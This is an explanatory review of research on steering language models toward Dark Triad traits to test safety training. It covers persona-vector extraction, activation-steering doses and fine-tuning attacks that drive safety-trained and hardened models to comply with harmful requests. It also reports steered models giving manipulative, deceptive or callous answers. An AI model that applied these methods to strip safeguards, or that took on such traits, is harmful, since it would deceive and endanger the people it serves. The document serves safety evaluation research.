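# Steering Language Models Toward Dark Triad Traits as a Test of Safety Training

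## The dark traits, and what it means to steer a model toward them

The Dark Triad consists of three overlapping personality traits that psychologists study in ordinary people: Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation), narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness). Steering a language model toward these traits means altering the model, or the conditions under which it runs, until its answers resemble those of a person who scores high on them. Some researchers do this to learn what behavior is being suppressed by safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave well.

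In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model that anyone can download, about reporting a colleague's error for personal advantage. The model had to answer with a digit from 1 to 5, where a higher digit meant a darker choice. Its average answer rose from 2.00 to 4.00 when the researchers amplified three patterns in its internal computation that they had linked to dark-trait answers. The model was only rating a described choice and did not actually report anybody. We can't tell from this increase whether the amplification brought out a disposition the model already had or created the higher rating by itself.

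### Three traits and their common core

*The Dark Triad of personality* (Paulhus and Williams, 2002) describes how psychologists arrived at the three traits separately. The study of Machiavellianism began with Richard Christie, who picked statements from Machiavelli's books and asked people how much they agreed with them. Those who agreed more also behaved more coldly and manipulatively in laboratory and real-world studies. Narcissism here means a milder form of the clinical personality disorder that still involves grandiosity, entitlement, dominance and a sense of superiority. Psychologists also adapted psychopathy from a clinical concept to one that applies to the general population. It combines high impulsivity and thrill-seeking with low empathy and low anxiety.

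The descriptions overlap so much that some psychologists suspected the three traits were one trait under three names. Paulhus and Williams tested this by giving 245 psychology students the standard questionnaire for each trait. The three scores correlated at between 0.25 and 0.50, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Of the Big Five, the five broad dimensions of personality, only low agreeableness was associated with all three traits. Only psychopathy was associated with low neuroticism. The students also said how familiar they were with 90 people, events and things, a fifth of which did not exist, and only narcissism was associated with a bias toward claiming familiarity. Paulhus and Williams concluded that the traits were "overlapping but distinct".

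They also reported that, in their own further work, psychopathy predicted a wide range of antisocial behaviour while Machiavellianism and narcissism did not. So even in humans, how strongly a high score on a dark trait indicates harmful conduct depends on the trait.

*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes the overlap between the traits as a "dark core", a disposition to maximise one's own gain while disregarding, accepting or provoking harm to others. The motive differs for each trait, such as strategic advantage in Machiavellianism or protecting a grand self-image in narcissism.

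The core of the dark traits seems to show most clearly in empathy. Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy (working out what another person feels) from affective empathy (sharing the feeling). People high in dark traits tend to have more or less intact cognitive empathy but less affective empathy. Lulla and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Wai and Tiliopoulos for this pattern. Someone with this profile can see that a colleague is frightened and treat the fear as useful information. In their own study of 318 adults, Lulla and colleagues found that affective dissonance, meaning pleasure at other people's suffering, was a central link between the three traits.

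### The questionnaires

The Short Dark Triad, or SD3, is a self-report questionnaire of 27 statements, nine for each trait. Respondents rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5, and their score for a trait is the average over its nine statements. One Machiavellianism item, in paraphrase, recommends storing up facts that could damage people later. For five items, agreement indicates less of the trait (a narcissist should disagree with a statement about being ordinary, for instance), so the scorer reverses those ratings before averaging. When the SD3's developers had friends, relatives and partners rate 65 people, the ratings agreed moderately well with the people's own scores, which gives the questionnaire some outside support in humans. Language models lack such raters, so anyone who gives one the SD3 must check its scores against its behaviour.

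The Affective and Cognitive Measure of Empathy (ACME) has 36 items, twelve each for cognitive empathy, affective resonance and affective dissonance. UC San Diego lists them all. One cognitive empathy item is about being able to tell that someone is afraid. One resonance item is about feeling terrible after hurting a person, and one dissonance item is about enjoying making others feel stupid. In the standard version, a high score means more empathy on all three scales, so a respondent who takes pleasure in cruelty scores low on dissonance. Berg and Lulla report the dissonance scale in reverse, so a high score means more sadistic enjoyment.

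Researchers disagree about whether these instruments measure three traits or two, mainly because of the overlap between Machiavellianism and psychopathy. In theory, the two are nearly opposite in impulse control. Machiavellians plan, wait and restrain themselves for long-term gain, while psychopaths act on impulse for immediate gain. This difference is hard to find in the data. *Measuring the dark triad* (Knitter, Hoffmann et al., 2025) cites a comparison of several questionnaires in which the two traits shared nearly 80 per cent of their variance. It also cites a meta-analysis that concluded that Machiavellianism scales in fact measure psychopathy. Machiavellians even score low on conscientiousness, although the theory describes them as careful planners.

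Defenders of the distinction reply that the two traits relate differently to outside criteria such as cheating and impulsivity, and that their Big Five profiles, though similar, differ in places. Knitter and colleagues counter that the relations with outside criteria seem to change with the questionnaire. They pooled eleven SD3 studies from the United States and Canada and traced part of the overlap between the traits to items about revenge, which appear in both scales. They recommend revising the SD3's items. If steering raises a language model's SD3 scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy together, the two increases may therefore reflect a single change measured twice.

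### What there is in a model to change

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. The numbers that define the function are called weights. Llama-3.3-70B has about 70 billion of them, which are stored with the model and stay the same from one conversation to the next. When the model runs, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer uses as input. Activations differ with every input text and exist only while the model is running.

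Developers first set a model's weights by training it to predict text from an enormous collection of human writing, which includes the work of plenty of manipulators, braggarts and bullies. They then adjust the weights through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more selective set of examples. Safety training is a form of fine-tuning. *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual methods: fine-tuning on non-toxic text that people prefer, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human judgements of the model's answers guide further adjustment. Such training makes cruel or manipulative answers rarer, but the model may still be able to produce them, which is why researchers run steering experiments.

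A researcher who wants dark-trait answers can intervene at three points. The simplest is the prompt, the text that the model receives. As a comparison with their main method, Berg and Lulla opened one set of conversations by telling the model that it was a deeply Machiavellian person. Prompting changes nothing inside the model, and anyone with access to a chat window can do it. But a model that follows instructions well should give Machiavellian answers after such an opening, so the answers may reflect instruction-following more than the model's own character.

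Activation steering leaves the text alone and alters the intermediate results. If *h* is the list of numbers at some layer, the researcher replaces it with

*h*′ = *h* + *c* · *v*

where *v* is a direction, a list of the same length that the researcher has tied to some trait, and *c* is the dose. With *c* at zero the model runs as usual. A larger *c* pushes every later layer's computation further along *v*, and a negative *c* pushes it the opposite way. The weights never change, so the effect ends when the researcher stops adding the vector. The method does require access to the model's internals, which is why so much of this work uses models with public weights.

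Fine-tuning on answers that express a trait changes the model's weights, so the change carries into every later conversation without a special prompt or continuing intervention. Strictly speaking, the result is also a different model from the one the researcher set out to examine. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Personality Traits of LLMs through Latent Features Steering*, compare training to a person's upbringing and a prompt to the pressure of the moment. The comparison helps explain the difference in permanence, but steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations as it generates text, has no obvious human equivalent.

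### Why evaluators borrowed these traits

Psychologists have spent decades building questionnaires and laboratory tasks around the Dark Triad. Instead of inventing a definition of bad character, an evaluator can therefore compare a steered model with a documented human pattern, such as intact cognitive empathy with reduced affective empathy. The traits also resemble what safety researchers fear from AI systems, and Lulla and colleagues name strategic deception, manipulation and reward-seeking. They also note that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on predicting what people feel, so a system could become good at finding a person's weak points without having anything that corresponds to concern for that person. They call a model with an induced dark trait a "model organism", by analogy with laboratory animals, because researchers deliberately give it a flaw in order to study that flaw.

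A pattern of scores is weaker evidence about causes in a language model than in a person, which limits any conclusion based on the analogy between them. In people, the pattern is evidence about causes because they generally do not know which answers go together. A language model was trained on an enormous amount of human writing, probably including a good deal of psychology, so it could reproduce the human pattern from its training text without any mechanism that resembles callousness in a person.

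### From GPT-3 to the 2026 studies

Researchers began by giving models the questionnaire. Li and colleagues, in a paper that first appeared in December 2022, gave the SD3 to GPT-3, an OpenAI model from before chat assistants became common. They presented each statement with the answer options in every possible order, collected three answers for each order and averaged them all, because the order alone can change a model's answer. GPT-3 scored 3.13 for Machiavellianism, 3.02 for narcissism and 2.93 for psychopathy. The human averages, from ten studies with 7,863 participants, were 2.96, 2.97 and 2.09.

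GPT-3 scored markedly higher on psychopathy than the average person, but random answering could produce the same result. All three of its scores are close to 3, the midpoint of the scale, which is about what random answers would average, while people average only about 2 on psychopathy. The scores of the later models that Li and colleagues tested are harder to explain this way. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to be less toxic, scored higher than GPT-3 on Machiavellianism (3.54) and narcissism (3.49) but lower on psychopathy (2.51). GPT-4 scored below the human average on psychopathy (1.85) and above the human average on the other two traits.

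Other groups got different results. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) placed nearly all the models it covered below the human norm for Machiavellianism and at or below it for psychopathy. In *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024), GPT-4 scored below the human average on the SD3, and most of the other models' answers varied so much that the researchers did not consider the traits stable. The particular models are now outdated, but the disagreement still matters because two careful teams gave GPT-4 the same questionnaire and reached opposite conclusions.

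The next step was to change the scores on purpose. Li and colleagues had already lowered a small Llama-2 model's dark-trait scores on the SD3 by fine-tuning it on answers to a Big Five questionnaire. In 2024 Thilo Hagendorff studied behaviour instead of questionnaire answers and found that prompts which elicit Machiavellian traits also trigger deceptive behaviour, according to a summary by Lulla and colleagues (who include Hagendorff). The same year, Yang and colleagues applied activation steering to two small Gemma models from Google. They used directions for attributes such as wealth, education and assertiveness, and the SD3 was one of their tests for changes in personality.

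More recent models still change their answers readily in response to prompts. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, under conditions that psychologists use to study faking. One prompt said that the answers would help to decide on a job at a psychological treatment centre, and another said that a court would use them. Most models scored lower on dark traits when the setting rewarded a good impression and higher when it rewarded a bad one. Explicit instructions to look bad had a much larger effect than the setting alone. Popa and colleagues used a large set of everyday scenarios instead of the SD3 because, they argue, human questionnaires presuppose introspection and a stable inner state. They cite earlier work in which models agreed both that they were extraverts and that they were introverts.

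An SD3 score alone, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence about a model. Two studies supply most of the direct evidence on steering toward dark traits. In March 2026, Lulla and colleagues fine-tuned models on as few as 36 questionnaire items, and in May, Berg and Lulla used activation steering. Both teams changed the model internally and then tested it on moral dilemmas and other tasks outside the questionnaire.

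## Deciding what the test is meant to show

An evaluator could draw four conclusions from a result like Berg and Lulla's, in which steering made a model's answers darker. The model may be able to give callous answers (a capability), or it may give them in ordinary use (a propensity). It may already contain a callous disposition that a small amount of steering brings out (a latent tendency). Or its safety training may fail against steering of that strength (a lack of robustness). An experiment that supports one of these claims well can be nearly useless for another, so evaluators should choose which claim to test before they run the experiment.

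### The evidence for each claim

A capability claim needs the least evidence. One clear success under any condition shows that a model can do something, whereas a failure may only mean that the evaluator asked in the wrong way. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes having a capability (competence) from showing it (performance). Even strong steering is acceptable here, provided it did not teach the model the capability being tested. For dark traits, the capability is seldom in doubt, since most chat models can write a convincing speech for a manipulative character in a play.

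Propensity is how often a model does something under its usual conditions, so the evidence has to come from the model without steering. Even then, propensity is hard to measure. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, object that most current tests reduce a tendency to one average, which changes with the mix of situations in the test. Many tests also rely on a model's answers about what it would do instead of putting it in a situation with consequences. Berg and Lulla's 1-to-5 ratings have the same weakness.

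Their alternative is to grade each task by how much of a tendency it tolerates. In one of their examples, a model with a preference for red must pick whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to spoil the choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference will. They model the chance of success on a task as

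*P* = *A* · σ(*a*(*θ* − *l*)) · σ(*a*(*u* − *θ*))

where *θ* is the strength of the model's tendency, *l* and *u* are the limits between which the model is likely to succeed, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. The constant *a* sets how sharply success falls off at the limits, and *A* scales the peak to 1. A model's successes and failures over many tasks then give an estimate of *θ*. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks outside it. None of the four tendencies in the study was a dark trait, but an evaluator could use the same approach to vary how much a model gains by betraying a colleague and find the point at which it starts to do so.

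Propensity also matters to regulators. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for AI tells providers to examine their models' propensities as well as their capabilities.

A latent tendency is harder to establish than either, because the evaluator is claiming that the model was already disposed to behaviour it seldom shows without steering. A small amount of steering should be enough to produce the behaviour, and steering of the same size in other directions should have much less effect. The evaluator should also have some independent sign that the tendency existed before the intervention.

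A model that resists one crude attack may fail against a slightly better one, so a claim that safety training is robust means little unless the evaluator states what kind of attack it withstood, how strong the attack was, and how hard anyone searched for a more damaging version.

### Harm as a function of the prompt and the push

Let *h*(*x*, *d*) be the probability that a model answers prompt *x* harmfully under intervention *d*, with *d* = 0 for the untouched model. Here *d* specifies both the kind of intervention and its size, and might be a steering vector at some dose or a round of fine-tuning on some dataset. We can then state the four claims in terms of different parts of *h*.

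| Claim | What it says about *h* |
|---|---|
| Capability | *h*(*x*, *d*) is well above zero for some prompt and some *d* that does not itself teach the behaviour |
| Propensity | The average of *h*(*x*, 0), over the prompts that the model meets in use, is high |
| Latent tendency | *h*(*x*, *d*) is low at *d* = 0 but climbs quickly for small pushes toward the trait, and much less for other pushes of the same size |
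| Robustness | *h*(*x*, *d*) stays below a stated level for every *d* of a stated kind and up to a stated size |

Most studies measure this function at a handful of points. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, mapped a larger part of it for the dark traits themselves. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether various statements were things it would say, using 1,000 yes-or-no questions for each trait. They varied both the steering dose and the number of earlier exchanges in the prompt in which the assistant had given dark answers, up to 128. A simple equation described the results:

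log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a*·*m* + *b* + *γ*·*N*^(1−*α*)

Here *p* is the probability of the dark answer, *m* is the dose and *N* is the number of examples. *b* is the log odds of the dark answer with no steering and no examples, *a* is the vector's strength per unit of dose, and *γ* and *α* describe how the examples add up. For doses left out of the fitting, the equation's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities across the three dark traits and two other personas.

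Without any examples, the dark answer becomes more likely than not once *m* exceeds −*b*/*a*. The dose needed therefore depends on both the model's starting odds and the quality of the vector. A model with *b* = −4 gives the dark answer about 2 per cent of the time before steering. A vector with *a* = 2 raises this to 50 per cent at a dose of 2, while a vector half as strong needs a dose of 4. An evaluator who compares two models by dose alone could conclude that one is darker when it was only steered with a better vector.

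The equation also suggests that a small push can help measure how often a rare answer occurs. If *b* is −7, the dark answer turns up about once in 1,100 tries, so measuring its rate directly takes many samples. A push that adds 5 to the log-odds raises the rate to about 12 per cent, and the evaluator can then work backwards to the rate without steering. This only works where the log-odds change linearly with the size of the push. Bigelow and colleagues found that the linear relation broke down at large doses, and they fitted it to averages over many questions rather than to single answers. In one other model, phi-4-mini, their steering had no clear effect.

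### The trouble with strong pushes

Any vector with a positive *a* will make the dark answer likely at some dose, whatever the starting odds, if the equation holds that far. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, proved a related result. They scored behaviour from −1 to +1 and showed that steering at dose *r* gives a score of at least

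tanh(*k*·*r* + arctanh(*B*₀))

where *B*₀ is the untouched model's score and *k* is a positive constant that depends on the model and the vector. As *r* grows, this approaches +1 from any starting point above −1. The proof assumes that the vector separates the two kinds of answer cleanly in the model's final layer. Wolf and colleagues wanted a way to guarantee good behaviour, but the mathematics works equally well in the other direction, and they also steered safety-trained models toward harmful and racist answers. Under their assumptions, the model's ability to answer ordinary questions falls with the square of the dose, while the behaviour at first changes in proportion to it. A small push can thus shift behaviour at little cost, and a large one damages the model as well.

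Fine-tuning is at least as powerful, since enough training can make a model produce almost any answer. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 models with public weights in nine ways, mostly by fine-tuning, and tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly the model complied. They excluded settings that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth. Every model, including five that other researchers had specially hardened, scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under the attack that worked best on it. In smaller trials, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an older relative of the model that Berg and Lulla steered, reached 0.93.

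These attacks also erased much of the difference between models. Mistral-7B-Instruct already complied often before any tampering, scoring 0.64, and it scored 0.90 afterward. The other unhardened models of about that size all ended between 0.86 and 0.90, although some had started far lower. Hossain and colleagues measured compliance with harmful requests, which is different from callousness or manipulation, but a test for dark traits would have the same problem. If nearly every model fails a test, failing it is poor evidence that something is wrong with a particular model.

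The limit on lost capability also matters, because a badly impaired model may agree to a harmful request and still be of little use to anyone who wants to do harm. When the researchers removed the limit, one attack on Qwen3-8B cut the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59 to 18 per cent.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an evaluator starts with a 10 per cent estimate that a model is unsafe, meaning that in ordinary use it would cause harm more often than some agreed rate. A strong push produces harmful answers in 95 per cent of unsafe models and in 90 per cent of safe ones. If the evaluator applies it and sees harm, Bayes' rule gives a new estimate of

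(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.095 / 0.905 ≈ 10.5 per cent.

The evaluator has learned almost nothing. Suppose instead that a low dose of steering produces harm in 60 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If a model produces harm at that dose, the estimated probability that it is unsafe rises from 10 per cent to 0.06 / 0.15, or 40 per cent.

| Push | Harm in unsafe models | Harm in safe models | Estimate after harm | Estimate after no harm |
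|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 95% | 90% | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| Low | 60% | 10% | 40% | 4.7% |

In the last column, a model that stays harmless under the strong push looks about half as likely to be unsafe as it did before the test. But the TamperBench results suggest that models will rarely stay harmless under such a strong push.

The change in the estimate depends on the ratio of the harm rate in unsafe models to the rate in safe ones, which is about 1.06 for the strong push and 6 for the weak one. A push can also be too weak. If it produced harm in 2 per cent of unsafe models and 1 per cent of safe ones, the ratio would be 2, and the evaluator would rarely see harm.

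Nobody knows how often steering toward dark traits produces harmful answers in flawed models or in safe ones. Evaluators could estimate both rates by applying the same steering to model organisms with a known flaw and to models that they have good reason to think safe. Random vectors of the same size would show how much harm comes from disruption alone. A hundred harmful answers from one model under one vector are not a hundred separate pieces of evidence, because a single quirk of the vector could have produced them all.

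### Finding the smallest effective dose

A low dose is only informative if the evaluator knows what counts as low, and steering doses have no common unit. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) tested several models, and the highest dose was 13 for one model and 4,096 for another. *Genesis Steering* (2026) scales its doses by the typical size of the activations at the layers involved. It raises the dose in steps of 0.5 and records, for each prompt, the lowest dose that changes the model's response without reducing it to degenerate text. It also reports the success rate at each dose, along with the share of degenerate and off-topic responses. Its benchmarks consist of harmful and harmless requests, but the same measurements would suit a dark-trait test.

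Testing at a single dose can mislead even when the measurement is accurate. Pinto compared steering in ordinary chat with steering in agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools. In all five cases that passed the checks for this comparison, the effect was larger in agents at one dose and smaller at another. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio of the two effects ranged from 0.067 to 1.108. Pinto therefore compared the doses at which each curve reaches its midpoint, and excluded doses so high that the chosen vector no longer did better than random vectors of the same size. The largest positive shift in the study came from a fitted midpoint beyond the dose at which the model's output became incoherent, so Pinto discarded it.

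Whether a defence appears to work also depends on the strength of the attack. Several of the defences in TamperBench were designed for weaker attacks, so Hossain and colleagues added a reduced attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2 per cent harmful data. After they tuned one defence, Booster, for this attack, it cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, the score still reached at least 0.82 with every version of the defences in this comparison.

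For fine-tuning, the number of training examples is a crude measure of dose, because some examples tell a model much more than others. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose counting bits of information. For each training example, they take the model's prediction error just before it trains on that example and subtract the finished model's average error on fresh examples:

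EDL = Σ (error before training on example *i* − final error on fresh examples)

The sum is the excess description length, or EDL. It is about zero for random answers, since they contain nothing that carries over to new cases. If a behaviour needs very few bits, the training probably brought out something the model could already do, whereas many bits suggest that the training probably taught it. Accuracy alone cannot separate the two, because a model that has an ability but does not show it scores the same as one that lacks it.

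This argument supports a latent capability better than a latent tendency. Donoway and colleagues point out that when a model already has several ways to respond, a few examples may be enough to select one. In the ideal case, each yes-or-no answer halves the possibilities, so ten answers could pick out one character, whether saint or psychopath, from a thousand that the model can play. Lulla and colleagues needed little data to induce dark traits, which suggests that the model could readily adopt them. To show that the model was inclined toward them, an evaluator would also have to find that equally specific harmless traits need more training.

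### Who is able to push the model

How strong a push is worth testing depends on who could apply one. If the weights are public, as Llama's are, anyone with the hardware can steer or retrain the model, so strong pushes are realistic. The practical concern is then how harmful an attacker could make the model, which the worst-case scores in TamperBench measure directly. Whether the model already had a harmful disposition matters less, since an attacker can give it one.

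A developer who fine-tunes a model for a product usually doesn't want to make it harmful, so the relevant test is training on harmless data. In TamperBench, such training raised harmfulness much less than deliberate attacks did. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's harmfulness score averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model through a service has to consider both, although it can screen the data they submit.

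Users of a closed service can only send text, so for them *d* is always zero. There is still an argument for tampering with such a model during testing. Nobody can try every prompt, so the worst behaviour that testers find with prompts may be milder than the worst that prompts can produce. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compare the problem to structural engineering, where buildings must withstand several times the load that anyone expects.

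They tested the idea on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had been modified by various methods meant to remove hazardous biology knowledge. The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five prompt attacks in 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat private prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute in 60. Tampering therefore gave a conservative estimate of what prompts could achieve, though the exceptions show that it is not a guaranteed upper bound. All the models came from one original, and the main experiment measured recovered knowledge, which is a capability. Whether the result holds for manipulation or callousness is an open question.

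Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) warn against reading such results the other way round in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. They proved, under assumptions they consider realistic, that a steered model's internal state almost certainly matches no state that any prompt could produce. Each possible prompt leads to one point in a continuous space, and adding a vector nearly always moves the state to somewhere between those points. They also tested a version of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had hardened against attacks. It complied with none of 572 harmful requests under a simple text-based attack, but with 91 per cent of them under steering.

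The theorem only rules out exact matches between internal states. A prompt could still cause the same behaviour through a nearby state or a different mechanism, and the same text-based attack raised the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct's compliance from 4 to 93 per cent. Mishra and colleagues also dispute Bigelow and colleagues' view that prompts and steering share a common mechanism. In their experiments, adding examples of compliance to a prompt moved the activations further from the steered ones, even as the model began to comply. The equation that Bigelow and colleagues fitted could still hold, because it predicts answers, and different internal changes can lead to the same answer.

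Che and colleagues' findings fit this warning. A model that withstands tampering will probably withstand prompts too, but one that fails under tampering may still be safe when users can only chat with it. For a closed service, harmful behaviour under steering is a reason to search harder for prompts that produce it. Mishra and colleagues recommend reporting the two success rates separately.

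## Inducing the traits by changing activations

Activation steering is quicker to try than the other way of altering a model internally, because the researcher can change the steering strength from one answer to the next. It is difficult to find a direction that represents callousness or manipulation rather than something that merely accompanies it. Many researchers start from a method that Chen, Arditi and colleagues published in *Persona Vectors* (2025), which needs only a trait's name and a short description. The traits they tried included "evil".

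### From contrasting answers to a vector

In the method that Lambert (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a capable language model writes pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts. One prompt in each pair calls for the trait and the other discourages it. *PERSONA* (2026), which applies this method to the Big Five, uses five pairs of prompts and forty questions likely to bring the trait out. Half of the questions are reserved for testing the finished vector. The model under study answers the other twenty under all ten prompts, producing 200 answers.

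One question for "evil" asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet that has a lot of cash in it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical evil answer, "keep the money and return the empty wallet". Another model then scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and again for coherence, and the researcher discards answers that fail on either. Without this filter, a refusal under an evil prompt would count as an example of evil.

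The researcher records the model's activations at some layer as it writes each answer, and averages them over the whole answer. The persona vector is the difference between the averages of the two sets:

*v* = (mean activation, answers with the trait) − (mean activation, answers without it)

Suppose an activation had three numbers instead of thousands. If the activations for the evil answers average (3, 1, 2) and those for the harmless answers average (1, 1, 3), then *v* is (2, 0, −1). Adding half of *v* to an activation of (2, 4, 2) gives (3, 4, 1.5). The middle number stays the same because its average was the same for both sets of answers.

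Both sets answer the same questions, so most of what the activations encode about wallets and neighbours cancels out. Any consistent difference between the sets stays in the vector, whether or not it is part of the trait. For example, an evil prompt makes the model play a character quite unlike a helpful assistant, so *v* may partly represent leaving the assistant role. Lambert describes work by Lu and colleagues that supports this concern. They extracted vectors for more than 275 characters, from engineers to tricksters, and the vectors differed most in how closely each character resembled the model's default assistant.

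The "evil" trait also mixes different motives. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the evil answers behind their vectors into psychologist Roy Baumeister's four kinds of evil: harm as a means to an end, harm for pleasure, harm in the name of an ideal, and attacks by people whose self-image is under threat. The last two were rare. Because a threatened self-image is close to the motive behind narcissistic aggression, such an "evil" vector is probably poorly suited to inducing narcissism, and an evaluator who wants that trait would do better to write prompts for it.

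The recipe fails if the model will not write the bad examples. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applied it to 53 traits in two models. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, refused to answer whenever the word "evil" appeared in its system prompt, so there were no bad examples from which to compute a vector. A vector from a fine-tuned version that would write them still worked on the original model, so a failed extraction does not show that a model cannot be steered.

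### Raising the dose

The researcher then applies the steering formula, *h*′ = *h* + *α* · *v* (where *α* is the dose), at a chosen layer for every word or piece of a word the model writes. This is usually the layer where the vector has the strongest effect, which differs between models. Zeng and colleagues most often got the best results at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b.

According to Lambert, a model given a dose of 0.5 of "evil" offers advice that is slightly less ethical but still mostly helpful. At 1.5 it suggests manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 it produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) gives an example in which the same figure of 2.5 reduced a different model's output to a string of repeated words, mostly "just", "it" and "right". Its coherence score fell by 90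 points. Its trait score also fell, by about 10, because garbled text does not express any trait well.

This is why trait scores tend to rise and then fall as the dose grows. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found this pattern when steering Llama-3.1-8B toward 50 behaviours. The trait peaked at low to moderate doses, while coherence declined as the dose increased. The usable range can be narrow. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all 313 answers from Qwen3.5-27B were coherent at a dose of 1, but only one met the study's criterion for misaligned behaviour. Only 63 answers were coherent at a dose of 3, and only four at a dose of 5.

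Some traits may have no usable range of steering strengths. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports three responses to increasing steering strength in one model. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew steadily until the output suddenly collapsed. Eagerness to use tools got worse at medium strengths and then settled into a new pattern at high ones. For persistence and risk calibration, steering only suppressed the model's habit of checking with the user, without producing a new behavior. A dark-trait vector that had this last effect could make a model less considerate without making it more exploitative.

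An evaluator has to measure coherence at every steering strength, and a standard benchmark may not be enough. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, steered two small models toward six traits, including evil. Coherence collapsed at lower strengths when they amplified a trait than when they suppressed it. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by no more than half a per cent for five of the six traits, even at strengths that had already made the models' prose incoherent. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, rated the fluency of the answers instead and used the highest strength at which the average stayed at 3.5 or more out of 5.

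### What later work has refined

Doses lack a common unit partly because *α* multiplies a vector of arbitrary length. In the 35-billion-parameter model, the deference vector wrecked the output at a multiplier of 3, which the autonomy vector tolerated. The study concludes that a vector's direction matters as well as its size, but the deference vector was also 2.7 times as long, so the same multiplier gave a larger push. Moskvoretskii and colleagues avoid this problem by scaling the vector to a length of 1 and then multiplying it by the typical size of the activations at that layer:

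*h*′ = *h* + *c* · *μ* · *v* / ‖*v*‖

Here *μ* is the average length of an activation and ‖*v*‖ is the length of the vector. The dose *c* is then the size of the push relative to an average activation, so 0.1 means a push one tenth as large. This makes doses easier to compare between models, although pushes of the same relative size can still have different effects.

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total. The standard method adds the trait vector to that total, which also contains everything else the model represents. Izawa and colleagues traced the trait directions to three attention heads in a single layer and steered only those. Attention heads are small components that carry information from one word to another. This gave the best balance of trait and coherence in 11 of 12 comparisons on Qwen2.5-7B and in 9 of 12 on Llama-3.1-8B. The exceptions on Llama came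 when they amplified the safety-related traits, a group that includes evil, so the method is least reliable for the kind of trait that matters here.

Other researchers adapt the steering to the text. Bhandari and colleagues steer at two layers, one fixed in advance for each trait and one chosen for each prompt according to how strongly the model responds there. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that a prompt changes a model's activations strongly at some words and barely at others, whereas a constant *α* applies the same strength at every word. Their method learns a separate strength for each word, and it outperformed earlier steering methods, especially when only highly coherent answers were compared. This would help an evaluator who wants a usable model with dark traits, but it might not help one who wants to find behavior that prompts can't produce, because the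 method learns to imitate prompting.

### Berg and Lulla's experiment

Berg and Lulla also compared dark and kind answers, but they amplified the features that differed most between the two instead of adding the whole difference vector. These features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few directions out of many thousands. Each direction is a feature, and another language model labels it based on the text that activates it.

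They took 140 statements from four questionnaires on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Llama-3.3-70B responded to each statement in two or three sentences, once as a manipulative, entitled and remorseless character and once as a kind and honest one, which made 280 conversations. They had first tried bare answers such as "I strongly agree", but these gave no useful contrast. The three features they selected are labeled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences". Because a single dark character combined all three traits, none of the features is specific to narcissism, psychopathy or Machiavellianism.

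As a check, Berg and Lulla repeated the search with 15 interpersonal scenarios they had written. The manipulation feature ranked first again. The only other feature in the top five both times was "whatever it takes", which they did not use for steering. The choice of two of the three features in the main experiment therefore depended on the search material.

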